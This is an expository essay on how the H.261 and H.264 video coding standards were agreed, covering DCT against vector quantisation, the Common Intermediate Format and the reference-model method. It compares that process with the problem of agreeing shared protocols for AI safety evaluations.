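# How the H.261 and H.264 video standards were agreed, and what this suggests for shared AI safety evaluation protocols

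## Video codecs, standards bodies and AI safety evaluations

A video codec is a matched pair of devices or programs. The encoder compresses video so that it fits through a communication line or onto a disc, and the decoder rebuilds the picture. H.261 and H.264 are published specifications for codecs. H.261, completed in 1990 for video calls over digital telephone lines, was the first video coding standard to see practical use. H.264 followed in 2003 and became the most widely used international video standard. Engineers from telephone companies and equipment makers wrote H.261 in a committee of the CCITT, the telecommunications standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The CCITT became ITU-T in 1993, and its video experts wrote H.264 with a second standards organisation. Many of these engineers worked for competing companies and brought their own designs.

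AI companies now have a problem that looks similar. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, but each company largely tests in its own way. An outsider comparing two companies' results often cannot tell whether the models differ or only the tests do. The codec committees had much the same problem, and had to agree on how to compare the candidate formats fairly before they could settle on one.

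### Why video needs compression

The larger of the two picture formats in H.261 has 352 × 288 brightness samples. Colour takes two more arrays of 176 × 144 samples each, coarser because the eye is less sensitive to colour than to brightness. At 8 bits a sample, one picture needs

(352 × 288 + 2 × 176 × 144) × 8 = 1,216,512 bits.

At 29.97 pictures a second, this comes to about 36.5 million bits a second. A basic digital telephone channel carries 64,000 bits a second (64 kbit/s), so the video needs about 570 times the channel's capacity, and a single uncompressed picture would take 19 seconds to send. Even if designers settle for a quarter of the picture area and ten pictures a second, the encoder has to shrink the data by a factor of 47.5.

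Video can be compressed this much because raw video is repetitive. In *History of Video Compression*, the engineer Cliff Reader (2002) attributes this to how cameras sample a scene. The pixel grid has to be fine enough everywhere to capture the sharpest detail that might occur, and the frame rate has to be high enough to capture the fastest motion, but most of any real picture contains neither.

In a video call, the wall behind the speaker is the same from one picture to the next. The simplest way to save data is to send only the regions that have changed and let the decoder repeat the rest. The first version of H.120, the CCITT's earlier video standard of 1984, used this method. But if a region has changed slightly, the encoder must either let the decoder repeat the old version, which is now wrong, or send the whole region again. Later codecs added a third option, in which the encoder sends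 only a correction and the decoder applies it to the old region.

Motion compensation makes the correction smaller. When the speaker's head moves three pixels to the right, almost every pixel along its edge changes value, although the only new thing in view is a sliver of wall. An H.261 encoder that uses motion compensation works through the picture in squares of 16 × 16 pixels. For each square, it searches the previous picture for a similar patch, up to 15 pixels away in each direction, and records the displacement as a motion vector. It then subtracts the patch from the square. If the match is good, the difference, called the residual, is mostly values near zero.

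The encoder next rewrites each 8 × 8 block of the residual as a sum of wave patterns. The committee chose this method, the discrete cosine transform, over vector quantisation. The encoder then rounds the strength of each pattern, which turns many of the values into zeros. The loss of picture quality comes from this rounding, and coarser rounding saves more bits. The encoder assigns short codes to common values and long codes to rare ones.

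The decoder reverses the process by fetching the patch that the motion vector points to and adding the residual. The encoder must also reconstruct each picture as the decoder does, so that it predicts from the slightly damaged picture the receiver holds rather than the clean one from the camera. Otherwise, the encoder's and decoder's pictures would differ more with each frame. Sullivan and Wiegand, in *Video Compression*, name better motion-compensated prediction as the major reason each generation of standards compressed more than the one before.

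### One format and many encoders

Video compression works only if both ends interpret the bits in the same way. In H.261, a new picture begins with fifteen zeros, a one and four more zeros. A manufacturer that chose a different pattern could still build a working videophone, but it could only call others that used the same pattern. Both ends must also share every code table and rounding rule needed to decode the rest of the stream.

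H.120, which preceded H.261, was only a partial agreement. The CCITT issued it in three parts, for regions with different television systems and line speeds, and the two regional parts used slightly different versions of essentially the same compression method. Schafer and Sikora suggest in *Digital Video Coding Standards and Their Role in Video Communications* that this may be one reason why H.120 never succeeded commercially. Poor picture quality was probably another. H.261 opens by giving the CCITT's basic objective as "to recommend unique solutions for international connections" (ITU, *Video Codec for Audiovisual Services at p x 64 kbit/s*, 1993). A single solution also made equipment cheaper, since chip makers could produce one design in large numbers.

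The committee specified the order and meaning of the bits in the bitstream and what a decoder must do with them. It left most of the encoder's design to the manufacturer. Under H.261, every decoder must be able to use a motion vector for each 16 × 16 square, but an encoder need not send any. The manufacturer also decides how the encoder finds its vectors and when it sends a block afresh instead of predicting it. The standard describes such choices as "not subject to recommendation".

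As Sullivan and Wiegand explain, the ITU and its partners have kept to this division in all their video standards, which are meant to make equipment work together, not to guarantee quality. A crude encoder that produces ugly pictures can still conform. The division appealed to manufacturers. A company gave up its private format but kept its engineering advantage, because a better encoder would produce better pictures on every conforming decoder, including those its competitors had sold.

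### How a Recommendation is made

The ITU is a specialised agency of the United Nations. Its members are governments (Member States) and companies and other organisations (Sector Members). It publishes its standards as Recommendations, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

The CCITT worked in four-year study periods, each ending with a Plenary Assembly. According to ITU's *CCITT*, these assemblies approved a list of technical subjects, known as Questions, referred them to study groups of experts from different countries, and adopted the Recommendations that the study groups had written. A study group could hand a hard subject to a smaller body. Study Group XV did so in 1984, when it set up the Specialists Group on Coding for Visual Telephony, which wrote H.261 under Sakae Okubo of the Japanese telephone company NTT.

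Members advance the work through written contributions, which may propose a new subject, a draft or a change to an existing text. The experts then look for a version that everyone can accept. Only Member States can vote, and they hardly ever do. In *Decision-making and collaboration in ITU-T*, Simão Campos (2022), a counsellor to one of the study groups, describes a recent formal vote as the first in more than 25 years' experience. Campos explains that consensus matters because the specifications are not binding and so need the support of the people who are supposed to use them. Chairs avoid even a show of hands, so that no government has to state its position before it is ready.

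Until 1988, standards could receive formal approval only at the end of the four-year period, according to Lightwave's trade-press article *ITU-T accelerates standards process*. Accounts differ on how quickly this improved. The Lightwave article gives a typical approval time of two years between 1989 and 1993, whereas ITU's *Standards approval* puts approval and publication together at around four years until the mid-1990s.

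Most technical drafts now pass in weeks. Once a study group consents to a text, the ITU posts it for a four-week last call, and if nobody raises a substantive point, the text becomes a Recommendation. Campos reports that from 2010 to 2021, drafts on this route took an average of ten weeks from consent to approval, and about three quarters drew no comments. If objections persist when a draft returns to the study group, the chair consults only the governments present, and any two of them can block it. Drafts with policy or regulatory implications take an older route, on which a single government can block approval. A text on AI safety testing could easily fall under that stricter rule.

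The technical contest usually takes place before approval, which is the last step. Schafer and Sikora describe a sequence that the standards bodies broadly share. Members first write down what the application requires. Laboratories then develop competing algorithms, and the committee compares them and selects one basic method. The former competitors then improve that method together until they have a draft that they can validate by computer simulation, hardware tests or field trials. The result is not necessarily the best technical solution available, because the members also weigh flexibility and implementation cost.

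In the collaborative stage, members of the H.261 group measured each proposed change against a reference model, which was a common codec design. In Reader's view, the committees combined techniques that researchers had first studied as rival, complete answers to video coding, and the result was better than any of them alone.

The second body behind H.264 is a joint committee for information technology run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, one for each country, and company engineers take part through them. The working groups also look for consensus, but the national bodies then vote on the draft, and at least 75 per cent of those voting must approve it before it is published as an International Standard.

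The Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG) started work under ISO in 1988, at first on video for digital storage media such as the CD-ROM. It became the ITU's partner, and in 2001 experts from both sides formed the Joint Video Team to finish H.264. The team's *Draft ITU-T Recommendation H.264 (a.k.a. “H.26L”)* (2002) has both an ITU number and an ISO/IEC number, so the same text had to pass both approval procedures.

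### What an AI safety evaluation consists of

An AI safety evaluation is a test that gathers evidence on whether an AI system could do, or help someone do, serious harm. For example, a developer might test whether its new language model, a program that writes text and computer code, can break into computers without expert help.

The developer first has to say whether it is testing the bare model or the product that customers will get, which may include filters that refuse certain requests. The tasks in this example are fifty small servers on a sealed-off network, each with a known security flaw and a secret string of characters stored behind it. A program called an evaluation harness presents each server to the model, passes on the model's commands, returns the output and records everything. It ends the attempt after, say, 200 commands.

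Elicitation is the testers' effort to draw out the model's best performance. They may improve the instructions, supply hacking tools, allow more computation or train the model further. A grader then decides whether each attempt succeeded. Here a few lines of code can check for the secret string, but a written plan has to be graded by a human expert or another model, and two graders may disagree. The threshold is the score at which the developer has committed to act. If it is 20 of the 50 servers, a model that scores higher may not go on sale without stronger safeguards. Finally, the testers write a report so that other people know what they did and what they found.

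Small choices in this procedure can decide the outcome. If the model has a 30 per cent chance of breaking into any given server on a single attempt, its expected score with one attempt per server is 15, which is below the threshold. If the testers instead allow five attempts and count a server as broken when any of them works, the chance for each server rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, and the expected score rises to about 42. That is above the threshold, so the developer makes the opposite decision, even though the model, the servers and the grader are the same. This calculation treats the servers as equally hard and the attempts as independent, and the rise would be smaller if the servers varied in difficulty.

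Both scores are legitimate, since one attempt may fairly represent a casual user and five attempts a patient attacker. Government testers have begun to write down principles for such choices. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, coordinates a network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union that works on AI measurement. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises what the network's members had agreed by the time of a 2025 meeting in San Diego. They agreed that evaluators should state their objective before designing a test, use it to choose between measuring best-case performance and expected real-world use, and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work.

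According to the same summary, participants had not settled how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models, how flexible a report template should be, or how much to disclose when a detailed method might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. In Schafer and Sikora's sequence, this is roughly a list of requirements, still some way from a chosen method.

Disagreement is also harder to notice in AI safety testing than in video. When two videophones can't hold a call because their formats differ, both makers' customers notice at once, whereas nothing visibly fails when two AI developers publish scores from different tests. Could developers still agree on one way of testing, as codec makers agreed on one format?

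## 1984 to 1986: discrete cosine transform against vector quantisation

H.120, the CCITT standard of 1984, came out of a European research project called COST 211. Seven countries began the project in the late 1970s to develop video conferencing over lines of about 2 million bits a second (2 Mbit/s). According to Reader, four of the countries built working codecs, which began communicating by satellite in June 1980. All seven ran computer simulations to improve the shared design and try alternatives.

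The regional versions of H.120 followed from older decisions about television and telephones. European television had 625 lines and 25 pictures a second, while North America and Japan used 525 lines and about 30 pictures. Telephone companies bundled calls at 2,048 kbit/s in Europe and 1,544 kbit/s in North America and Japan. A European codec could work with an American one only at the lower American bit rate, and only with equipment to convert the lines and picture rate.

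An H.120 codec treated pixels one at a time. It predicted each pixel from its neighbours or from the previous picture and sent the prediction error, rounded to one of 16 values. To keep up with the line, the encoder first discarded much of the picture. A television camera delivers each picture as two fields, one with the odd lines and one with the even lines, and H.120 cut each field to 143 lines of at most 256 samples. It halved the samples again in moving areas and sometimes skipped whole fields. At 50 fields a second, this leaves

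256 × 143 × 50 = 1,830,400 brightness samples a second,

so a 2,048 kbit/s line had about 1.1 bits for each sample, before any allowance for colour and sound. The picture was coarse, and it became coarser when somebody moved.

The Specialists Group of 1984 had a mandate to finish a third part of H.120 and to design codecs for multiples of 384 kbit/s and of 64 kbit/s. Its members at first regarded the two sets of bit rates as separate problems. At 384 kbit/s, the H.120 samples would get about 0.2 bits each. A codec that gives every coded pixel its own codeword needs at least one bit for each, so it could refresh only about a fifth of those samples. Many members had worked on H.120, and in Reader's account its pixel-by-pixel prediction was their natural starting point. But the low bit rate favoured methods that code many pixels together. The two main candidates were the discrete cosine transform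 and vector quantisation.

### How the discrete cosine transform codes a block

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) exploits this by replacing a list of pixel values with another list of the same length, in which most entries are close to zero. For a row of eight pixels x₀ to x₇, it computes eight numbers X₀ to X₇, called coefficients:

Xₖ = ½ cₖ Σ xₙ cos[(2n + 1)kπ / 16], summed over n = 0 to 7,

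where c₀ = 1/√2 and every other cₖ = 1. Each coefficient measures how much of one particular wave the row contains. X₀ belongs to a flat wave, so it is proportional to the average brightness. X₁ belongs to a smooth slope from one end of the row to the other, and X₇ to a wave that changes sign at every pixel.

The table follows a row of pixels that crosses a soft shadow, from the original values to the ones a decoder would show.

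| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixels | 98 | 102 | 108 | 117 | 125 | 131 | 137 | 138 |
| Coefficients | 338.0 | −41.3 | −2.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −1.1 | 0.2 |
| Divided by 8 and rounded | 42 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuilt pixels | 99 | 102 | 108 | 115 | 123 | 130 | 135 | 138 |

The transform itself loses nothing, since the eight coefficients determine the eight pixels exactly. The rounding, called quantisation, happens in the third line, where the encoder first divides every coefficient by a step size, here 8. Only two numbers survive, 42 and −5, and the encoder sends those with a short code meaning that the rest are zero. The decoder multiplies by 8 again, which gives 336 and −40, and adds up the corresponding waves:

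xₙ = ½ Σ cₖ Xₖ cos[(2n + 1)kπ / 16], summed over k = 0 to 7.

No rebuilt pixel is wrong by more than 2. If the line is busy, the encoder can raise the step to 16. The two remaining numbers then shrink to 21 and −3, which usually take fewer bits, but the largest pixel error grows to 4.

For a square block of 8 × 8 pixels f(x, y), the formula has one cosine for each direction:

F(u, v) = ¼ c(u) c(v) ΣΣ f(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ / 16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ / 16].

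Computing each of a block's 64 coefficients directly takes 64 multiplications, or 64 per pixel for the whole block. But the formula is separable, so the encoder can transform the eight rows first and then the eight columns of the result. Each row or column takes 8 × 8 = 64 multiplications, so the whole block takes 16 × 64 = 1,024, or 16 per pixel. At ten pictures a second, each with 352 × 288 brightness samples, this comes to about 16 million multiplications a second. Known shortcuts reduced this further. The encoder also needs the inverse transform, because it has to keep a copy of the decoder's picture.

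After quantisation, the non-zero values of a typical block cluster in the corner that holds the slow waves. An encoder reads the block along a zigzag path from that corner, so that the zeros collect into long runs, and sends the length of each run instead of each zero. Reader credits Andrew Tescher with the zigzag path, in 1976, and Wen-Hsiung Chen with combining it with the DCT, variable-length codes and an end-of-block code in the Scene Adaptive Coder, first described in 1981. Chen's coder stored outgoing bits in a buffer and increased its quantisation step size as the buffer filled, so that a varying stream of bits fitted a line of fixed speed. The American firm Compression Labs built working hardware for it at 1.5 Mbit/s.

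Researchers had worked with several other transforms before the cosine transform. The Fourier transform treats a row as if it repeated endlessly, so the jump from the last pixel back to the first produces strong fast waves that the picture does not contain. The Hadamard transform needs only addition and subtraction, an advantage when multiplication was slow, but its waves are square, and diagonal edges came out as staircases. The Karhunen-Loève transform is the best possible in theory for pictures whose statistics are known exactly, but real pictures vary from place to place and the computation is heavy. In 1974, Nasir Ahmed, T. Natarajan and K. R. Rao published the cosine transform, which in effect joins the row to its mirror image before applying the Fourier transform. This removes the jump at the ends, and the calculation needs no complex numbers. For pictures in which neighbouring pixels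 are very similar, its performance approaches the theoretical best.

A hybrid codec combines the transform with prediction from the previous picture. In work reported in 1979 and published in 1981, J. R. Jain and A. K. Jain put motion-compensated prediction before the transform, as H.261 later did. By 1985, Staffan Ericsson had a simulated hybrid codec working at 50 kbit/s, less than the capacity of one digital telephone channel.

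### How vector quantisation codes a block

Vector quantisation (VQ) uses a numbered list of sample blocks, called a codebook, instead of waves. The encoder and decoder hold the same codebook. The encoder finds the entry most similar to the block it is coding and sends that entry's number, and the decoder outputs the entry with that number.

In this example, the first four pixels of the row above, 98, 102, 108 and 117, form a block, and the codebook contains a flat entry (104, 104, 104, 104) and a rising one (96, 102, 110, 118). The encoder adds up the squared differences between the block and each entry. The total is 36 + 4 + 16 + 169 = 225 for the flat entry and 4 + 0 + 4 + 1 = 9 for the rising one, so the encoder sends the number of the rising entry.

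The bit rate depends on the size of the codebook. In a codebook of 256 entries, each entry's number takes 8 bits, because 2⁸ = 256. If each entry is a block of 4 × 4 pixels, those 8 bits cover 16 pixels, which is 0.5 bits per pixel. At one byte per pixel, the whole codebook takes 4,096 bytes, a modest amount of memory even in 1985.

Larger blocks need far larger codebooks. At the same 0.5 bits per pixel, a block of 8 × 8 pixels gets 32 bits, and a codebook using all of them would need 2³² entries, or about 4.3 billion. At one byte per pixel, it would fill 275 billion bytes. A block of N pixels at R bits per pixel needs 2 to the power RN entries, so doubling the width of the block raises the number of entries to its fourth power. Block size matters because pixels resemble one another over some distance. According to Reader, the resemblance has largely gone by about sixteen pixels. A codec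 limited to 4 × 4 blocks has to describe the same smooth wall again every four pixels.

The search also requires a lot of computation. Comparing one 4 × 4 block with one entry takes 16 multiplications, so a full search through 256 entries takes 4,096, or 256 per pixel, sixteen times as many as the row-and-column DCT. Arranging the codebook as a tree reduces this to 16 per pixel, the same as the DCT. At each of eight levels, the encoder compares the block with two representative blocks and follows the nearer one, making 16 comparisons in all. But the encoder has to store about twice as many blocks and sometimes misses the best entry.

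The usual method for making a codebook, which Yoseph Linde, Andrés Buzo and Robert Gray published in 1980, starts with a provisional codebook and a large collection of blocks from training pictures. A program assigns every training block to its nearest entry, replaces each entry with the average of the blocks assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the total error stops falling. The result depends on the training pictures, so a codebook trained on faces may have few good entries for a page of text held up to the camera. The encoder can send new entries during a call, but each 4 × 4 entry takes 128 bits, as many as the numbers for sixteen blocks.

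Vector quantisation was nonetheless a serious candidate, for both theoretical and practical reasons. Any method that turns a block into a fixed number of bits has, in effect, a codebook, which is the list of all the blocks its decoder can produce. A DCT codec with a fixed number of bits per block is therefore a vector quantiser whose codebook follows a formula. The best codebook of the same size without that restriction must do at least as well on average. In practice, vector quantisation also allowed a simple decoder that only looks blocks up in a table. This would have been a large saving in broadcasting, where one encoder serves millions of receivers, but it mattered less in video calls, where each terminal has to encode as well as decode.

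### From Martlesham to Tokyo

Reader gives the fullest account of the selection. It is a draft written sixteen years after the event, but Okubo helped with the part on H.261, and it cites the group's papers by number. The dates come from Okubo's (2004) index to the group's archive.

In 1984, the COST 211 committee met at Martlesham in England, where British Telecom had its research laboratories, and saw a demonstration of hybrid coding with the DCT. The demonstration impressed the committee, and it also influenced the CCITT group because many of the same people sat in both. The work soon moved from pure pixel prediction to prediction plus a second method, either the DCT or VQ.

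At its first meeting, in Tokyo from 11 to 14 December 1984, the Specialists Group resolved to "avoid competition on standards". An American paper of November 1984 described two video conferencing codecs already in use in the United States. The Compression Labs codec used a transform and predicted the coefficients from one picture to the next. The codec from the Japanese company NEC predicted individual pixels using motion compensation. The group held its second meeting in Holmdel, New Jersey, in April 1985.

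At the third meeting, in Turin in September 1985, the group reviewed four kinds of algorithm. One was pixel prediction in the style of H.120, also called 3D prediction because it uses the picture's two dimensions and time. The others were hybrid coding with the DCT, hybrid coding with VQ, and pyramid coding, which generally sends a small, coarse picture first and then the corrections that sharpen it. Sweden, the Netherlands, France, West Germany, the United Kingdom and Italy jointly proposed a DCT hybrid. For each block, their encoder could ignore the previous picture, predict from the same position in it, or predict with motion compensation. It could also skip unchanged blocks and drop the highest-frequency waves. Four Japanese organisations, KDD, NTT, NEC and Fujitsu, compared three candidate algorithms and drew attention to side information, the bits that specify each block's mode and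 motion vector. At low bit rates, these bits take up a noticeable share of the line's capacity.

The Turin meeting decided to concentrate on "interframe prediction with further processing". This fixed the general shape of the codec but left the second stage open, including the choice between the DCT and VQ and whether the stage belonged inside or outside the prediction loop.

The same meeting addressed the split between two television systems that had divided H.120. Its answer was the Common Intermediate Format (CIF), which every encoder sends and every decoder receives, whatever camera or screen is used. The group took the picture size from European television, using 288 lines, half of the 576 visible ones, and took the rate of 29.97 pictures a second from American and Japanese television. A European terminal therefore has to convert the rate, which it can do by repeating or skipping pictures,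 and an American terminal has to convert the 240 visible lines of each field into 288.

CIF, which Reader calls "a brave compromise", was neither region's ideal format, and it burdened both about equally. A format with 288 lines and 25 pictures a second would have suited Europe, and one with 240 lines and 29.97 pictures a second would have suited North America and Japan. CIF has about 20 per cent more pixels a second than either. European equipment also repeated pictures unevenly, but this was harder to notice because low-rate codecs usually skipped many of the pictures anyway. The shared format let terminals connect across the Atlantic without a converter.

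At the fourth meeting, in Ipswich from 21 to 24 January 1986, the group confirmed CIF and dropped 3D pixel prediction. By then, the Japanese companies had submitted a general structure for the codec and a coding strategy for the DCT version. The strategy dealt with blocks with large coefficients that did not fit the statistical model. Sweden, the Netherlands, France and West Germany sent further results on DCT hybrids.

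At the fifth meeting, in Tokyo from 25 to 28 March 1986, the group dropped VQ and fixed the block at 8 × 8 pixels for both brightness and colour. It also wrote down a common design, Reference Model 1, as the basis for later work. In the report of the meeting, the group changed the width of a CIF picture from 360 to 352 pixels, which suits the new blocks. Colour is sampled at half the resolution, so a line of 360 pixels has 180 colour samples, which do not divide into blocks of eight, whereas a line of 352 pixels has 176, or exactly 22 blocks.

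### Fourteen proposals to one?

The CCITT is often said to have received 14 proposals based on the DCT and only one based on vector quantisation. This claim appears to come from the opening pages of Mohammed Ghanbari's textbook *Standard Codecs*, published in 2003, seventeen years after the decision.

The committee's papers are consistent with such a count. The report of the March 1986 meeting is document 103 in Okubo's index, so the group had issued about a hundred papers by the time it dropped VQ, and fifteen of them could easily have been proposals. But Reader gives no total. Reader's history cites five papers from the same period that deal mainly with DCT designs. They are the joint European papers of September 1985 and January 1986, the Japanese strategy, and two papers from Sweden and France. None of the papers cited in the history has VQ in its title. This is weak evidence, because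 Reader cites papers mostly for what they contributed to the eventual standard, and VQ contributed little because it was rejected.

The count also depends on what is treated as a proposal. The six European countries and four Japanese organisations make ten backers of the DCT, but they backed it in two joint papers. Counting backers could therefore give a total of fourteen even if there were fewer than fourteen different codecs.

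The usual account also has a problem with dates, because it puts the proposals in the late 1980s, when VQ was already out of contention. MPEG received fifteen proposals for its own contest in October 1989, as Reader notes in a later passage. Perhaps somebody attributed MPEG's total to the CCITT, although the matching numbers don't prove it.

The papers confirm that a hybrid VQ scheme was among the candidates at Turin, and that the DCT had backers in both Europe and Japan before the group decided. The 14 to 1 ratio remains unconfirmed, so it would be unwise to base an argument on it.

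### Why the group dropped vector quantisation

Reader records the decision against VQ but gives no reason for it. The case against pixel prediction is better documented. In a 1985 conference paper, Toshio Koga and two colleagues compared motion-compensated pixel prediction with a motion-compensated DCT hybrid at 0.1 to 0.3 bits per pixel. The hybrid gave sharper moving pictures and coped better with changes of scene. Pixel prediction did better only where a moving object uncovered the background behind it. Koga had developed predictive codecs for NEC, which sold them, so he had little motive to favour the hybrid, and the result carries some weight. But the paper does not compare the DCT with VQ.

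The explanations for VQ's defeat are therefore inferences from how the two methods work. Block size is a stronger explanation than the more obvious one, the computation needed to search the codebook, because a tree-structured codebook needs only about as many multiplications as the DCT. The DCT handles a block of 8 × 8 pixels easily, while a plain codebook for that block is impossible at 0.5 bits per pixel. VQ designers could work with larger blocks, for instance by coding a block in several stages, but each such method gave up part of the theoretical advantage that made VQ attractive.

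The DCT's flexibility probably mattered too. The group wanted one codec for several line speeds, from 384 kbit/s up to about 2 Mbit/s. A DCT encoder can adjust to each speed by changing its quantiser step size, whereas a simple VQ codec needs a different codebook, or a different part of a tree-structured codebook, for each rate.

A shared codebook would also have been awkward for a standards committee, because the members would have had to agree on which video to train it on. A fixed codebook of 256 blocks is a table of 4,096 numbers derived from that video, and a company whose customers mostly showed documents would have wanted different training pictures from one whose customers mostly showed faces. The DCT is a formula that any company can implement without training pictures. This is a plausible reason to prefer the DCT, but there is no sign in Reader's account that anyone raised it.

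The DCT is also the basis of the JPEG format for still pictures. The JPEG committee chose it in January 1988, almost two years after the Tokyo meeting, so the video group was not following JPEG's lead.

### Whether this was a contest

In December 1984 the members resolved to "avoid competition on standards", although the title of "DCT against VQ" suggests two camps and a winner. They may have meant that the regions should not again produce rival standards, as they had with H.120, which would still have allowed algorithms to compete within the group. On a stricter reading, the members would not compete with each other at all.

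The group's work lies somewhere in between. Methods competed, since the group started with four kinds of algorithm and ended with one. Companies also had something to lose, as NEC and Compression Labs already had codecs in use and the American firm PictureTel released a motion-compensated DCT product in 1986.

Yet the participants did not divide neatly by method. NEC was the best-known maker of products that used pixel prediction, but it put its name to the Japanese paper on DCT coding in January 1986, the same month the group dropped pixel prediction. It had therefore begun work on DCT before the decision. Six European countries had also merged their ideas into one proposal before the Turin meeting. After that meeting settled on prediction with further processing, the members still disagreed about one component of the codec, but they could develop the other parts together. A laboratory that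 preferred VQ could lose that argument and still contribute to the motion vectors, the picture format or the bitstream.

No company's codec became the standard unchanged. PictureTel's was the closest, with motion compensation and an 8 × 8 DCT. According to Reader, however, it coded motion vectors and the positions of the non-zero coefficients differently from H.261, and it had no mode for coding a block without prediction. Every manufacturer, including PictureTel, therefore had to redesign something, which must have made the outcome easier for the others to accept.

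Reader also mentions no public call for proposals or scored ranking of the candidates at these meetings. MPEG and the later video groups used both in their contests. The selection of 1985 and 1986 was closer to a discussion among colleagues who eliminated options as they learned more, and some of them had been building codecs together since before 1980. This is good evidence that competing companies can settle on a common method when they already share a project, but much weaker evidence about companies that have never worked together, which is closer to the position of AI developers.

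## 1986 to 1990: reference models, trial hardware and the finished H.261

The outline the Specialists Group agreed in March 1986 left open the codes for motion vectors and coefficients, the rounding rules, the filters and the order of the bits. The members spent almost four more years on these details. They tested most changes by computer simulation against the reference model. Several laboratories then separately built trial codecs and connected them.

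### The reference model method

Okubo (1995), in *Reference model methodology*, describes the reference model as a yardstick that the group replaces with a better one after each round, until the performance is good enough. In a typical round, a laboratory programmed the current model, changed one element and ran both versions on the same video clips. It reported how many bits the change saved at equal picture quality, or how much quality the change added at an equal bit rate. Other laboratories then tried the change, and if they confirmed the gain, the group included the change in the next version of the model.

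Changing one element at a time made the results much easier to interpret. If two laboratories had compared complete codecs and one had looked better, nobody would have known which of its parts had caused the improvement.

The laboratories usually measured quality by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB):

SNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / e),

where 255 is the largest pixel value and e is the root-mean-square difference between the original and decoded pixels. For example, Hitachi ran the seventh model on a clip called "Claire" at 59.4 kbit/s. In one picture, e was 3.82, which gives an SNR of 36.5 dB. Halving the error would add 6 dB. The members also watched tapes of the decoded clips at their meetings, because an average error can hide a small but ugly fault on a face or an edge.

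The group produced eight versions of the reference model, from Reference Model 1 (RM1) in March 1986 to RM8 in March 1989. The written description had to be exact enough for different laboratories to program the same codec from it, and this took several attempts. When European laboratories programmed RM6, they found "some ambiguous parts" in the description and issued a corrected text (CCITT, *Modifications to doc # 396 Description of Reference model 6*). Several Japanese institutes then ran RM7 and still got slightly different results. They suggested that the accuracy of their inverse DCT calculations might be the cause (CCITT, *RM7 Simulation Results*, 1989).

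At the Oslo meeting in March 1989, members compared their results for the unmodified RM7. The results were similar, and the members concerned tracked down a remaining discrepancy in the number of bits used for certain codes (CCITT's *Report of the Fifteenth Meeting in Oslo* (1989)). This check was essential because a reported gain of 3 per cent would mean little if two laboratories' results already differed by 5 per cent on the unmodified model.

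The clips also needed checking. Swedish and French engineers found that a widely used clip, "Salesman", had a faulty first line and a flicker caused by noise that alternated between odd and even pictures. At Oslo, a Dutch member warned against drawing conclusions from a single clip.

The group also tightened its rules. In March 1988, members agreed that anyone presenting a coding scheme at the next meeting should describe it in enough detail for others to verify it (CCITT's *Report of the Twelfth Meeting in The Hague* (1988)). Six months later, they said they had entered a "convergence period" and would now consider a different algorithm only if it was "significantly superior to the RM version existing at that time" (CCITT's *Report of the Thirteenth Meeting in Paris* (1988)).

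This rule gave the existing design a large advantage. At the same Paris meeting, Japanese members reported that vector quantisation, which the group had dropped in 1986, performed about as well as the DCT when they substituted it in RM5. Which method was better depended on the clip. Under the rule, equal performance was no longer enough to replace the existing method. The rule was still reasonable for a committee that wanted to finish, since every change of method would have reopened details it had already settled.

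### Two changes the group adopted

The first versions of the codec gave each coefficient its own codeword, including the zeros between other values. In November 1986, West Germany proposed a two-dimensional code, which uses one codeword for a run of zeros and the nonzero value that follows it. For a block that reads 3, 0, 0, 1, 1 along the zigzag path, the older code uses five codewords, while the two-dimensional code uses three, for the pairs (0, 3), (2, 1) and (0, 1). Both also add an end-of-block code.

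The saving arises because zeros are common. *1D versus 2D VLC for coefficient coding* (1988), a CCITT paper by European members, gives the probability of a zero as about 0.6 in "Claire". In theory, a symbol that common needs only log₂(1/0.6), or about 0.74 bits, but a separate codeword cannot be shorter than one bit. Codewords that cover several symbols avoid some of this waste.

The German engineers reported savings of 11 to 20 per cent on two clips. Reader points out that this was only three or four bits per block, which implies that an average block took between 15 and 36 bits. In March 1987, NTT, KDD, NEC and Fujitsu tested the same idea and found a saving of 3.5 to 10 per cent at equal SNR. Reader treats this as confirmation. Both tests showed that the code helped, but their ranges do not overlap, perhaps because the laboratories used different clips or settings.

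Later tests made the advantage look even smaller. In March 1988, the four Japanese organisations put a version of the code into trial hardware and recorded three ten-second sequences with each method (CCITT's *Two-Dimensional VLC for Transform Coefficients* (1988)). They found it hard to see any difference, although they had to alter the code table to suit the hardware, which may have weakened the result. That December, the European members asked whether the simpler, one-dimensional code would do, and found the two about equal in performance and cost. The group then chose the two-dimensional code for its next trial hardware because it included the one-dimensional code as a subset (CCITT's *Report of the Fourteenth Meeting in Florida* (1988)). The code became part of H.261 more than two years after it was first proposed. If the members had relied on the original figure, they would have made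 the same choice but expected too much from it.

The macroblock had a clearer benefit, but only at low bit rates. A macroblock is a 16 × 16 pixel square, made up of four 8 × 8 brightness blocks and the two colour blocks that cover the same area. In mid-1987, West Germany, France, the United Kingdom and others proposed that these blocks share one motion vector and one description of how the encoder coded them.

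By a rough calculation, sharing one vector across each macroblock helped more at low bit rates. A CIF picture contains 396 macroblocks, or 1,584 brightness blocks. If each vector took only two bits, one vector per brightness block would take 3,168 bits per picture, and one per macroblock would take 792. At 64 kbit/s and ten pictures a second, each picture has only 6,400 bits, so sharing reduces the proportion used for vectors from about half to an eighth. At 384 kbit/s, the proportion falls from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. Real encoders use fewer bits for vectors than this, since they send none for a still background.

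Tests in 1987 supported this reasoning. According to Reader, macroblocks improved performance at 64 kbit/s but not at 384 kbit/s. The group adopted them in RM5. They did no harm at the higher rate, and one structure could now serve both rates.

### Where measurement did not settle the matter

In Okubo's view, an outstanding feature of the method is that a group can base its decisions on "purely technical characteristics". This fits much of the record, but some measurements contradicted one another, and others left the group to choose between options with different advantages.

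The contributions on quantisers were the most contradictory. Members disagreed about whether the steps should be uniform, how wide a band of small values the encoder should round to zero, and how often it should be able to change the step size. Reader reports that some contributions reached opposite results, probably because the codec as a whole was not very sensitive to these choices.

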